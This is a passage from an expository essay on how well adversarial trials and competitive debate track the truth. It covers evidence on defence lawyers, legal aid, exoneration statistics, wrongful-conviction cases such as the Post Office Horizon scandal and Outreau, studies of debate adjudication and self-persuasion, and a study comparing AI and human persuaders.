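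The two studies had different results on experience. In Las Vegas, clients of a lawyer with ten years in the office received 17 per cent less time in custody than clients of one in the first year. In Texas, the better lawyers were less experienced and less likely to have attended a leading law school. Neither study assigned experience at random. A public defender's office may keep its best people, while private lawyers who still accept court appointments after 20 years may be the ones who couldn't find better-paid work. Experience, race and law school together explained only 8 per cent of the variation among the Texas lawyers, so a court could not pick good lawyers from their CVs.

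These differences show that the individual lawyer matters as well as the budget, but they don't isolate skill in argument. A lawyer may do well by working harder, finding evidence or negotiating. Mikdash and colleagues think the racial difference arises from work before trial, such as dealing with prosecutors. About 90 per cent of American criminal cases end in guilty pleas, according to Abrams and Yoon, so most of these lawyers' results didn't depend on persuading a jury. The evidence is therefore much stronger for preparation as a cause than for eloquence. It is less clear how much of that preparation is investigation, since it also includes time spent persuading clients to accept a plea.

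### Repeat players and private wealth

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the American legal scholar Marc Galanter argued that some parties have an advantage that doesn't depend on their lawyer's talent. An insurance company or a large landlord is a "repeat player" that goes to court regularly, while an injured driver or a tenant may go only once. The repeat player can draft the contract and keep records with a future dispute in mind, learns how particular courts behave, and can settle a case that might set an unfavourable precedent. This argument is harder to test than the effect of having a lawyer, because researchers can't randomly assign people to be landlords or tenants.

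Prosecutors are repeat players too. According to Anderson and Heaton, Shinall's *Slipping Away from Justice* (2010) found that the prosecutor's skill affected trial outcomes more than the defence lawyer's did. Philadelphia's public defenders regularly handled murder cases and shared what they learned, which gave clients who might face only one murder charge in their lives some of a repeat player's advantages.

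A party also needs money to search for evidence. In the model by Demougin and Deffains, adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost than inquisitorial procedure. Inquisitorial procedure may still be better, because the state controls all the spending on investigation. Under adversarial procedure, that spending depends mainly on what individuals can afford, and inequalities in the model can be large. As the earlier example of ten experts and two showed, a court can be biased when one side searches more than the other, even if neither side lies.

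An unregulated market for lawyers could in theory favour the truth. A lawyer who earns a fee only by winning will prefer clients with good evidence, so the best lawyers might tend to represent the side that is right. But a defendant with a bad case can hire equally good lawyers by the hour.

### Which result was right

Random assignment shows that the advocate changed the outcome, but not whether the change was an improvement. If the estimate for murder convictions in Philadelphia is correct, the error rates under the two kinds of lawyer add up to at least 11 percentage points, but either kind could account for most of the errors.

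Better defence makes verdicts more accurate only if more than half of the convictions it prevents would have been of innocent people. Suppose that 10 of every 100 convicted defendants are innocent, which is Spencer's rough estimate for a set of American trials. Investigators who look for alibi witnesses might prevent 10 of the 100 convictions, 8 of innocent people and 2 of guilty ones, leaving 6 fewer errors. If lawyers instead prevented 10 convictions by being equally persuasive for every client, they would spare 1 innocent person and 9 guilty ones from conviction, adding 8 errors. Convictions fall by the same number in both cases, so judging the effect on accuracy also requires knowing whether the advantage comes from investigation or from argument.

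If better lawyers prevented 19 of the 100 convictions, at least 9 of those 19 would be convictions of guilty people, even if the lawyers saved every innocent defendant. An effect as large as Philadelphia's is therefore unlikely to consist mostly of corrected errors, unless false convictions for murder were much more common than Spencer estimated. They may have been, if we count defendants who killed someone but lacked the intent required for murder and so were guilty only of a lesser crime. This would fit the finding that public defenders' clients were about as likely to be convicted of something but less likely to be convicted of murder.

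A criminal court may want better defence lawyers even if they make its verdicts less accurate overall. If one false conviction is as bad as ten false acquittals, the lawyers who were equally persuasive for guilty and innocent clients did slightly more good than harm, because they prevented 1 false conviction and caused 9 false acquittals. Someone who cares only about accuracy can't use this argument, and has more reason to want equally strong advocates, as designers of AI debate generally do.

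### Remedies

Offering people legal aid, the obvious remedy, doesn't always help them. In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) studied 207 people who were appealing over unemployment benefits. Some were offered help from a respected clinic that Harvard law students run under faculty supervision. The offers did not bring the expected gain. According to *Iatrogenic Legal Assistance* (2011), a law blog's comment on a draft of the study, they even hurt the claimants.

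The trial was too small to settle whether lawyers help people win such appeals. About three-quarters of the claimants won whether or not they had an offer, and with only 207 people the margin of error on the difference is roughly 12 percentage points either way. The trial also compared people by whether they were offered a lawyer, and some people without an offer find help elsewhere. If 90 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other had a lawyer, the difference in win rates between the groups would be only half the effect of having a lawyer. Greiner and Pattanayak warn against generalising too much or too little from the result.

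Effective legal aid probably depends on paying lawyers for their work. Mikdash and colleagues cite an analysis by Landon (2024) in which a statewide cut in lawyers' hourly pay was associated with 5.5 per cent fewer dismissals and 6.5 per cent more incarceration. In 2012, Philadelphia raised the lead lawyer's fee in a death penalty case to $10,000, whether or not the case went to trial. This removed the financial reward for going to trial, but the city still paid nothing extra for preparation. The effect of better lawyers might shrink if every defendant had one, because prosecutors and judges could respond, for instance by offering less generous plea deals.

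Requiring both sides to share more evidence could make the result depend less on the lawyer. Anderson and Heaton note that in most American jurisdictions, the parties to a criminal case must share much less evidence before trial than the parties to a civil one. The defence lawyer often meets the government's witnesses for the first time in court and has to improvise the cross-examination. Anderson and Heaton suggest questioning witnesses before trial, sharing more evidence, using checklists, and having larger teams with more investigators who are not lawyers. They call these ideas preliminary, and their study did not test them. Disclosure would give a poor defendant access to what the police had found, but it wouldn't fund a search for witnesses the police had missed.

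A court can also do some of the investigating itself. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2012), in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?*, randomly offered some people facing eviction in a Massachusetts housing court a lawyer for the whole case, and referred others to a lawyer for the day. They found no statistically significant benefit from the fuller help. Part of the reason may be the court's own staff. *Randomized Evaluation*, a set of slides by the same researchers, describes housing specialists who investigated, pressed the parties to settle and told them how the case was likely to end. Where officials do this much, a tenant may lose less by having little legal help. But an official can follow up only the leads she hears about, and a tenant without a lawyer may not realise that a broken boiler or an old letter from the landlord matters to the case.

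## Wrongful convictions as a record of error

Exonerations identify particular errors, which the random assignment of lawyers does not do. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 3,646 exonerations in the United States from 1989 through 2024.

An exoneration may end with a pardon, an acquittal at a new trial, or a prosecutor's decision to drop the charges after a court has overturned the conviction. These decisions differ in how strongly they establish innocence. Harold Levy quotes examples from the Registry's report for 2025 in *False or misleading forensic evidence remains a major factor* (2026) and *Putting the spotlight on 'Official misconduct'* (2026). DNA on the weapons used in a 1987 Chicago murder excluded all six men convicted in the case. Subramanyam Vedam left a Pennsylvania prison after more than 40 years because his lawyers found mistakes in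 the state's analysis of the bullet wounds and evidence that discredited a key witness. Discrediting the prosecution's evidence removes the proof of guilt without proving innocence, so a few exonerated people may be guilty.

### Which errors come to light

An error comes to light only if somebody reinvestigates. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, explain that most convicted Americans never have a lawyer again after their conviction, and that appeals usually have little to do with guilt. By contrast, courts review nearly all death sentences repeatedly. Death sentences make up less than 0.1 per cent of prison sentences but accounted for about 12 per cent of exonerations between 1989 and early 2012.

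Professional help also matters. Innocence organisations or prosecutors' own review units took part in 63 per cent of the exonerations in 2024. Cook County, which includes Chicago, had 488 exonerations by July 2025, more than any other American county. CBS News' *Wrongfully convicted Chicago man realizes dream now that he's freed from prison* reports that one reason is the active review unit in the county prosecutor's office. The people exonerated in 2024 had been wrongly imprisoned for an average of 13.5 years, whereas someone with a six-month sentence would be released before such help could begin.

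Dividing known exonerations by all convictions is therefore a mistake. In 2006, Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court cited an error rate of 0.027 per cent calculated this way. As Gross and colleagues point out, the numerator came almost entirely from murder and rape cases, while the denominator included every felony conviction, even for car theft and tax evasion.

### Recorded causes

The Registry recorded these contributing factors in the 147 exonerations of 2024:

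| Factor | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Perjury or false accusation | 106 | 72% |
| Official misconduct | 104 | 71% |
| Inadequate legal defence | 48 | 33% |
| False or misleading forensic evidence | 42 | 29% |
| Mistaken identification by a witness | 38 | 26% |
| False confession | 22 | 15% |

The shares add up to far more than 100 per cent because an average case involved between two and three of these factors. In some cases, one factor led to another, as when a detective pressed a witness to lie. The cases are also not independent, since seventeen of them go back to a single Houston narcotics officer, Gerald Goines.

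By April 2026, the Registry had recorded 97 exonerations for 2025, 72 per cent of them with official misconduct and 40 per cent with false or misleading forensic evidence. The figures in the table are provisional because the Registry expects to find more exonerations, and it has already raised its total for 2024 from 147 to 158.

Such lists lack a comparison group. *Predicting Erroneous Convictions* (Gould and co-authors, 2013) supplies one by comparing wrongful convictions with "near misses", in which prosecutors charged an innocent person but no conviction followed. False confessions and official error were about as common in both groups, so they probably make an innocent person more likely to be charged but not, once charged, more likely to be convicted. Withheld evidence, forensic errors and a weak defence were among the factors that distinguished the wrongful convictions from the near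 misses. This comparison is better evidence about trials than the Registry's percentages because it separates the factors that lead to charges against an innocent person from those that keep the court from correcting the error.

### Estimates of the error rate

To estimate the rate of wrongful convictions, researchers need a group of convictions in which most errors eventually surface. Gross and colleagues chose the 7,482 death sentences imposed in the United States between 1973 and 2004. Legal proceedings begun by the end of 2004 cleared 117 of these defendants, or 1.6 per cent. That figure understates the rate of wrongful convictions, partly because many of the sentences were recent. More than a third of the defendants had also moved from death row to an ordinary prison sentence, after which they were only about one-eighth as likely to be exonerated.

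The researchers therefore estimated what would have happened if everyone had remained under threat of execution. Let hₜ be the share of those still under threat at the start of year t whose exoneration begins in that year. The chance of exoneration within n years is then

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ).

An invented example shows the effect. Of 1,000 people on death row, courts clear 10 during the first decade, then move 490 to life imprisonment when it ends. They clear another 10 of the remaining 500 in the second decade. In total, courts clear 20 of the original 1,000, or 2 per cent, but the chance of being cleared for someone who stays on death row throughout is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3 per cent. Using real data, Gross and colleagues estimated this chance at 4.1 per cent or more.

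This method assumes that people who leave death row are as likely to be innocent as those who stay. The true rate is higher than the estimate if judges are more willing to reduce a sentence when they doubt the defendant's guilt, or if some errors are never discovered even on death row. It is lower if some exonerated people were guilty. Gross and colleagues consider their estimate conservative. The Death Penalty Information Center quotes Gross as saying it implies that more than 200 additional innocent people have been sentenced to death since 1973, most of them later resentenced to life in prison "and then forgotten".

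Loeffler, Hyatt and Ridgeway (2018), in *Measuring Self-Reported Wrongful Convictions Among Prisoners*, asked people entering one state's prisons to report anonymously which crimes they had been convicted of and which they had committed. Those who called their conviction wrongful then picked their reasons from a list ranging from complete innocence to weaker complaints. About two-thirds said their conviction was correct. Eight per cent claimed to be innocent, and 6 per cent did so consistently and plausibly.

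Loeffler and colleagues regard 6 per cent as an upper limit. The figure ranged from 2 per cent for drunk driving to 40 per cent for rape. The rape figure is hard to accept as an error rate, because people convicted of it may deny the crime even in an anonymous survey, or sincerely believe that the victim consented. Still, the survey covers ordinary crimes and guilty pleas, both of which are underrepresented among exonerations.

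The estimates cover different groups and do not contradict each other. Gross and colleagues' 4.1 per cent is a minimum for death sentences, Loeffler and colleagues' 6 per cent is a maximum for one state's new prisoners, and Spencer's figure of roughly 10 per cent is for jury convictions in four cities. None covers minor convictions that do not lead to prison. Zalman and Norris reviewed most of the published estimates and criticise them for ignoring, or making unsupported assumptions about, innocent people who plead guilty or are convicted of minor offences.

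### Where the contest broke down

The most common kind of official misconduct in the 2024 cases was failing to disclose evidence that would have helped the defence, which occurred in 95 of the 147 cases. In 2025 it occurred in 55 of 97. American prosecutors have had a constitutional duty to hand over evidence favourable to the accused since *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). Davis Vanguard's *More Than 600 Death Penalty Cases Overturned because of Prosecutorial Misconduct* (2026) reports that courts have reversed more than 200 capital convictions or death sentences because prosecutors failed to disclose such evidence.

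Milgrom and Roberts's argument depends on both parties having the documents. A criminal defendant often lacks them, since the police collect most of the evidence. An adversarial trial also gives prosecutors, who want to win, a reason to interpret their duty of disclosure narrowly. The penalties for violating that duty are weak. According to Davis Vanguard, courts often let a conviction stand even after finding misconduct, reasoning that it made no difference, and one study found that they almost never referred the responsible prosecutors for discipline. In Boudreau and McCubbins's experiments, even a small fine made experts more honest, but the fine applied to every lie.

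In other cases, the defence heard the false evidence but could not expose it. At Gilbert Merritt's murder trial in Virginia, an acquaintance testified that Merritt had confessed his involvement. She later recanted and said a detective had coerced her into testifying. A cross-examiner could have suggested coercion to the jury, but without a lead he would have been guessing. In Minneapolis, a man told police he was certain he had seen Sherman Townsend run from a burgled house. Years later, in prison, the witness admitted that he was the burglar. An investigator might have discovered this before the trial, and the Registry lists inadequate defence as a factor in the case.

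The Registry has no category for truthful evidence that a jury disbelieved, although this must have happened whenever an innocent defendant testified. Gould and his co-authors found that innocent defendants who called a family member as a witness were more likely to be convicted than to be near misses. Jurors have some reason to discount a mother who says her son was at home, since the mothers of guilty men say so too. The prosecutor can cast doubt on her testimony without proving that she is lying, by reminding the jury that she loves her son. But an innocent person who was at home in the evening may have no other witness.

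When a defendant pleads guilty, opposed advocates never argue the case at trial. Guilty pleas account for about 95 per cent of American felony convictions but only about a quarter of exonerations. On these figures, a conviction at trial is about 57 times as likely to lead to an exoneration as one by plea. This ratio is not a measure of how much more often trials go wrong, because defendants who plead guilty get much lighter sentences, and mostly grave cases justify the work an exoneration requires (National Registry of Exonerations, 2015).

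An innocent person can have good reason to plead guilty. A defendant with a 30 per cent chance of conviction and a ten-year sentence faces three years in prison on average, so a plea offer of one year may seem attractive. Kerry Max Cook, twice sentenced to death in Texas, won a new trial and in 1999 pleaded guilty in return for immediate release. Two months later, a DNA test linked another man to the victim's clothing, but it took Cook another 25 years to clear his name.

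The laboratory in Harris County, Texas, tests seized substances even after the defendant has pleaded guilty, which gives a rare view of how often innocent people plead guilty in minor cases. Over four years, courts cleared nearly 140 people who had pleaded guilty to possessing drugs when the substances were not drugs. The National Registry of Exonerations expects that the same practice nationwide would reveal thousands of such errors. These defendants had lawyers, and a chemical test would have settled the matter, but they pleaded guilty before the results were available.

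### The Post Office Horizon prosecutions

The largest known series of wrongful convictions in modern Britain combined most of these failures. From 1999, the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, entered each sale, and Horizon calculated how much cash they should have. If they had less, their contract generally required them to make up the difference. Many couldn't explain the shortfalls, and some signed accounts they knew were wrong so they could keep trading. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting based on Horizon data. The Post Office privately prosecuted about 700 of these cases itself, and was also the investigator and the supposed victim.

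English law once required a party relying on computer records to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed this rule in 1999, and courts then presumed that a computer was reliable unless there was evidence to the contrary. Only the Post Office and Fujitsu had that evidence. A subpostmaster could see her own transactions, but not the records of known faults or of what Fujitsu's engineers had done to her accounts. In Shin's model, the burden of proof works well when it falls on the side more likely to hold the evidence, but in these cases it fell in practice on the subpostmasters, who couldn't get it.

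This weakened Seema Misra's defence at her trial in 2010. She admitted false accounting but denied stealing about £74,000. Her expert could suggest ways Horizon might have failed, but did not have the records to show that it had. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution, the jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. In 2013, a lawyer advising the Post Office concluded that the engineer had known about faults in Horizon and failed to disclose them. The Post Office did not pass this advice on to Misra.

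Many others never had a trial. Jo Hamilton, whose accounts were about £36,000 short, pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge. The Post Office's own investigator had found no evidence of theft.

Each court also saw only one branch, where theft looked more likely than a computer fault. Suppose there are 12,000 branches and Horizon wrongly reports a serious shortfall at 1 in 1,000 of them each year. It is then correct for 99.9 per cent of branches but still produces 12 false shortfalls a year. If 12 subpostmasters also steal each year, half of the people accused are innocent. Only the Post Office could see how many people were reporting the same problem, and subpostmasters have said it told them nobody else was reporting it.

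The truth came out in another adversarial trial, after 555 claimants led by Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, sued the Post Office and their expert gained access to the fault records. In 2019, the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls many times and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and called the prosecutions "an affront to the conscience of the court". Parliament cancelled most of the rest by statute in 2024.

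The same arrangement of opposed lawyers and experts before a judge therefore failed when only one side had the records, but worked once both sides had them. The claimants settled for nearly £58 million, but most of the money went to lawyers and to the investors who had funded the case.

### Failures under judge-led procedure

France gives its most serious cases to an investigating judge, who questions witnesses and collects evidence for and against the accused before the trial. In 2001, one such judge, Fabrice Burgaud, took over an inquiry into child abuse in the northern town of Outreau. Myriam Badaoui admitted abusing her children and accused many other people, including a priest and a taxi driver. Some of the children's statements seemed to confirm what she said. Burgaud questioned the accused in front of several accusers at once, although defence lawyers wanted separate confrontations,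 in which the accusers could not have followed one another's answers.

One of the accused, Daniel Legrand, told the judge that he had seen the murder of a little girl, and Badaoui confirmed the story. Legrand later said he had made it up to expose the accusers. The police dug for a body and found nothing, but the case against the others continued.

At the trial in 2004, Badaoui said that she had lied about 13 of the defendants, then retracted the admission. The court acquitted seven of the 13 and convicted six. An appeal court in Paris reheard the whole case in 2005 and acquitted the other six after Badaoui again admitted lying. By then, several of the accused had spent up to three years in custody, and one had died there. Burgaud, the investigator, had no client and had the duty and the power to look for evidence on both sides. He seems to have done what Damaska feared, forming a theory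 early and then reading new evidence in its light. The defence lawyers had found a weakness in his method, but they could only ask him to change it.

In the Netherlands, professional judges decide criminal cases without a jury and rely heavily on a written file. In 2003, a Dutch court convicted the nurse Lucia de Berk of murdering patients at hospitals in The Hague, and an appeal court upheld her life sentence the next year. A statistician had put the odds of her being present at so many deaths and emergencies by coincidence at one in 342 million. He got this figure partly by multiplying the probabilities from three wards. This method is wrong because it makes a nurse look more suspicious with every ward she works on; three unremarkable probabilities of 0.5 multiply to 0.125. The hospital had also reclassified some incidents as suspicious only after it began to suspect her.

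Even a correct calculation would not have given the probability that de Berk was guilty. If chance alone produces such a pattern for 1 nurse in 10,000, and 1 nurse in 100,000 is a murderer, among a million nurses about 100 innocent nurses will show the pattern, and 10 will be murderers. The appeal court said it relied on medical evidence instead, chiefly signs that a baby had been poisoned. A doctor and a philosopher of science, neither a party to the case, campaigned for a review. New experts found that the baby could have died naturally, and a court acquitted de Berk in 2010.

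English adversarial procedure had failed to stop a similar mistake. At Sally Clark's trial in 1999 for the murder of her two baby sons, a paediatrician put the chance of two natural cot deaths in such a family at 1 in 73 million. He had squared the chance of one such death, which assumes that the two deaths could not have shared a genetic or household cause. The jury convicted her. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, after her lawyers learned that a pathologist had not disclosed laboratory results pointing to an infection.

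Opposed advocacy is therefore not the only cause of such errors, and replacing it would not eliminate them. It seems more directly to blame when a party hides evidence to win, whereas the Outreau investigation suffered because no one had enough power to challenge it. But a few notorious cases cannot show which failure is more common.

### Why exoneration counts cannot rank countries

Researchers have started a European Registry of Exonerations, and others have collected cases within single countries. Such cases can show that false confessions or bad forensic evidence also mislead judge-led courts. But having fewer recorded exonerations does not show that those courts err less often, because the count also depends on how well a country reinvestigates convictions. If two countries each convict 1,000 innocent people a year, and one later identifies 5 per cent of them and the other 0.5 per cent,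 the first will have 50 exonerations and the second 5.

Countries also count different things. An English appeal court quashes a conviction because it is "unsafe", and need not decide whether the person is innocent. In France, an appeal against a conviction for a serious crime is a complete new trial, so the courts corrected the Outreau convictions within 18 months by an ordinary appeal. American appeal courts do not normally rehear the facts, so the same correction there might have taken decades and been recorded in the Registry as six exonerations. The seven people acquitted at the first Outreau trial would appear in neither country's list, despite their years in custody. Some civil law countries also convict people without a contest. Germany and Switzerland deal with many minor cases by penal order, a written conviction and sentence that becomes final unless the accused objects in time.

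False acquittals leave almost no record. Since 2005, English courts have been able to order a new trial for a serious crime if there is new and compelling evidence against someone previously acquitted of it. The first person convicted this way was Billy Dunlop, who confessed to a murder after being acquitted of it in 1991. Few guilty people confess after an acquittal, and the police have little reason to reopen a case that they can hardly ever bring back to court. A reform that prevents false convictions may eventually lead to fewer exonerations, but any additional guilty people who go free will not appear in the figures.

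## Whether winning a competitive debate tracks the truth

A court's verdict concerns something that happened, so later evidence can show that it was wrong. The result of a competitive debate is harder to prove wrong, because the adjudicators decide only who argued better. Tournaments are still informative, since they separate argument before a judge from the police work and plea bargaining behind many wrongful convictions. The debaters are also skilled and argue sides they did not choose.

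### Two formats

In British Parliamentary debate, the format of the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC), two teams of two argue for the motion and two teams argue against it. Speakers learn the motion 15 minutes before the debate and prepare with only their partner, without the internet. Each of the eight speakers has seven minutes. During the middle five minutes of a speech, opponents may offer interjections of up to 15 seconds, and the speaker should accept at least one. Adjudicators rank the teams from first to fourth, so each team also competes with the other team on its side.

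WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual*, first compiled for the 2015 championships, asks adjudicators to judge as an "ordinary intelligent voter" would. This imaginary voter follows the news closely but has no specialist knowledge and no view on the motion. Adjudicators should reward plausible reasons for thinking that an argument is true and important, if the speaker explains them clearly. They should ignore how many arguments a speaker makes, how clever or original the arguments are, and the speaker's accent.

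Adjudicators should also ignore most of what they know about the subject. They may discount a false claim on their own initiative only if it contradicts common knowledge or is wildly implausible. An economist who judges a debate about trade therefore has to act as a lay judge. But WUDC tells adjudicators not to reward a fallacy, even if an ordinary voter would have fallen for it. WUDC overhauled the manual in 2021 and updated it again for the 2026 championships, so some details may have changed.

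American policy debate gives evidence a much larger role. Teams of two debate the same resolution for a whole school year, usually a proposed change in government policy, and switch sides between rounds. They research it for months, read out quotations from published sources and cross-examine each other. Many judges treat an unanswered argument as conceded, which encourages debaters to speak very fast and make as many arguments as they can. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that uses a large collection of this evidence to compete in full policy debates.

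### Why win rates reveal little about truth

The senior adjudicators who set motions try to choose ones with reasonable arguments on both sides. If they succeed, each side will win about half the time, however well or badly the adjudicators who judge the debates assess the arguments. An even win rate therefore shows that the motions were well balanced, but it doesn't show whether the better-supported answer usually wins. Cases that reach trial are also selected, but nobody chooses them for balance.

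Many motions also have no answer that evidence could establish. "This House regrets the EU's introduction of the freedom of movement" depends partly on facts about wages and migration, but also on how much a person values national control over borders. Even if every motion were purely factual, a team's record would mainly measure its skill. A team that won all nine preliminary rounds at a world championship, on randomly assigned sides, would probably have argued for the wrong answer in several of them.

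### How far adjudicators agree

Adjudicators may still agree about who argued better. Monash Debaters' *Comparing Experienced Judges and Lay Judges* describes a study at the 2014 HWS Round Robin, an invitational tournament for 16 of the world's best teams. The researchers added panels of three lay judges to the 20 preliminary debates. They recruited 40 staff and students at the host college who had no experience of competitive debating and gave them a half-hour introduction. Every judge wrote down a ranking before discussing the debate with their panel.

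A ranking of four teams contains six pairs of teams, and the researchers counted the pairs that two judges ordered differently. Based on their averages, two experienced judges on the same panel disagreed on about 2.0 of the six pairs and two lay judges on about 2.2, while two random rankings would disagree on 3 on average. The difference between experienced and lay judges was not statistically significant. No experienced panel agreed completely at the start.

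These figures mean that two experienced judges agreed about 67 per cent of the time on which of two teams had done better. Spencer's simple formula for judges and juries gives them an accuracy of about 79 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the lay judges. As with juries, the true figures are probably lower. They also measure how accurately judges identified the more persuasive team, so even perfect accuracy would not show that the winning team was right about the motion.

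Discussion brought the rankings of the two kinds of panel fairly close together. Their final rankings differed on no more than one pair of teams in 44 per cent of cases, and on two pairs in another 28 per cent. But if the lay panels had decided the results throughout the tournament, two of the four teams in the final would have been different.

Speaking order also affected the results. The closing opposition team, which speaks last, tended to do better, and the opening government team, which speaks first, tended to do worse. This pattern was stronger among the lay judges, so it probably does not come from habits that adjudicators learn on the debating circuit. Monash Debaters report the same pattern in seven years of results from this tournament and at the 2014 world championships. The last team has heard everyone else's arguments, and nobody can answer its final speech. Tournaments can compensate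 by moving teams between positions from round to round. Someone using a debate to settle a single question would have to repeat it with the order reversed.

### Debaters who come to believe their side

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied how debaters' assigned side affects what they believe. Their surveys covered 19 motions and 473 debaters from 58 countries at four British Parliamentary tournaments, two held in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. The tournaments assigned sides at random, so any consistent difference in belief between sides must result from the assignment. Debaters answered questions at the start of the tournament, after preparing for each debate, and after the debate but before hearing the result.

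In the main questions, debaters estimated how likely a factual statement was to be true. For the motion on freedom of movement, one statement was that more than 35 per cent of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area, Europe's passport-free zone. If true, this would help the side that regretted free movement. Schwardmann and colleagues also asked debaters how likely it was that a team supporting the motion would come first in at least half of the other rooms. Because this question excluded the debater's own room, it measured confidence in the case rather than in their own ability.

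The researchers paid for accuracy. A debater who reported a probability of r per cent won a cash prize with probability

w = 1 − (R − r/100)²,

where R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who thinks that a statement is 70 per cent likely to be true has a 0.79 chance of winning if she reports 70, but only 0.78 if she reports 80 and 0.70 if she reports 100. Honest answers therefore pay best.

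At the start of the tournament, the two groups held the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters on each side gave more credence to the facts that suited them, leaving a gap of 7.2 percentage points between the sides. The gap in confidence was 5.9 points. After an hour of argument, the factual gap was still 5.1 points. The researchers measured confidence again only online, where the gap went from 6.9 to 7.9 points. Neither change was statistically significant, although the study could have missed a modest one. Much of the factual gap remained the next day.

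The debaters had listened to their opponents, since at the online tournaments the average number of arguments they could list for the opposing side rose from 2.8 before the debate to 3.5 afterwards. Disagreement due to politics also shrank. Before the debate, debaters whose political views fitted the motion gave 4.6 points more credence than others to the facts that supported it, and the gap fell to 1.4 points afterwards. Hearing both sides thus seems to have moderated the opinions debaters brought with them, but to have had little effect on those they adopted with their role. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that this is because the debate kept reinforcing the role, while many debaters were arguing against their own politics.

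The factual gap was about 4 points among debaters with more than the median years of experience, compared with 10 for the others, but the confidence gap was about the same in both groups. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. Adjudicators at the online tournaments expected the bias and overestimated the factual gap, predicting 10.5 points when it was 7.8. Like the forensic experts in Murrie's study, the debaters shifted towards a side that somebody else had chosen for them.

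The bias also made debaters less accurate. Online adjudicators who answered the same factual questions without a side to defend had a 0.69 chance of winning the prize, compared with about 0.65 for the debaters. Under the payment formula, answering 50 to every question would have given a 0.75 chance. Both groups were therefore overconfident about these facts, and the adjudicators probably could not tell when a speaker got one wrong.

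Debaters whose beliefs fit the side they drew received higher speaker scores. This held even for beliefs they reported before learning their side, which the assignment could not have influenced. But the relationship was statistically weak, with p-values just below 0.10, and Schwardmann and colleagues call it only indicative. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports a similar advantage for AI models that argue for their prior beliefs on subjective questions. If sincere advocates do argue better, this favours the truth only when their beliefs are more often right than wrong.

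### What sways a voting audience

Intelligence Squared US holds public debates in which two or three experts on each side argue about a motion in front of a live audience. The audience votes before and after the debate, and the winner is the side whose share of the vote increases more, so a side can't win merely by being more popular at the start. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) analysed 108 of these debates. Supporters of the motion won 52, opponents won 53, and three were ties.

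The researchers identified each side's main points by finding the 20 words that most distinguished its opening statements. In a debate about whether young Americans "don't stand a chance", one side's words included "debt" and the other's included "volunteer". They then tracked these words, and new ones that came up later, through the discussion. Winners took up more of the points their opponents introduced. In 50 examples that annotators checked by hand, the side taking up the point was challenging it in 26 and supporting it in 7, while the rest were unclear or not real points. Zhang and colleagues could predict the winner from these patterns up to 65 per cent of the time, whereas how much each side had spoken predicted the winner no better than chance.

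This is mildly encouraging, because opposed advocates can correct each other only if they respond to what the other side said and the audience notices. But counting words can't show whether the winners' responses were correct.

In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) tried to separate content from style in 118 debates from the same series. Their statistical model classed each topic within a debate as strong or weak for each side, and combined this with language features such as pronouns, questions and emotional words. It predicted the winner correctly in 87 debates, compared with 78 for a model that used only the language features. That is only nine more, and 87 was the best result among several versions of the model. One version that started from random guesses about which topics were strong got 80 right. Better support comes from three people who rated the topics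 without knowing who had won. On average, they considered 44 per cent of topics strong for the winning side and 30 per cent strong for the losing side.

A "strong" topic in this research is one that persuades, whether or not the argument is sound. In a debate about the death penalty, a speaker for abolition claimed that one could demonstrate a 4.1 per cent error rate in death sentences. The figure was apparently Gross and colleagues' estimate, which is a projection, not a count of demonstrated errors. An opponent replied that an innocent person was more likely to die in prison if sentenced to life. The model classed the first argument as strong and the second as weak. Yet Gross and colleagues' data support the reply, because exoneration became much less likely once a prisoner left death row.

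### Debating champions against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well elite debaters persuade ordinary people. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. Each held one-on-one text conversations with online participants about British policy. The debaters had chosen the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Leading AI systems argued for the same positions with other participants. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes.

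The champion debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Amateurs who had done well in an earlier persuasion contest raised it by 7.2 points, only slightly less than the champions. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After the coaching, the AI still raised agreement by 4.1 points more than the debaters did.

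The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length. Without limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limits also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false.

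Unlike a debate, these conversations had only one advocate. The participants could object, but no skilled opponent pointed out false claims or argued for the other side. The policy questions had no correct answers, so the experiment could measure changes of opinion but not mistakes. Most of the change had faded five to ten months later, when the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

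### The case for and against debate as a test of claims

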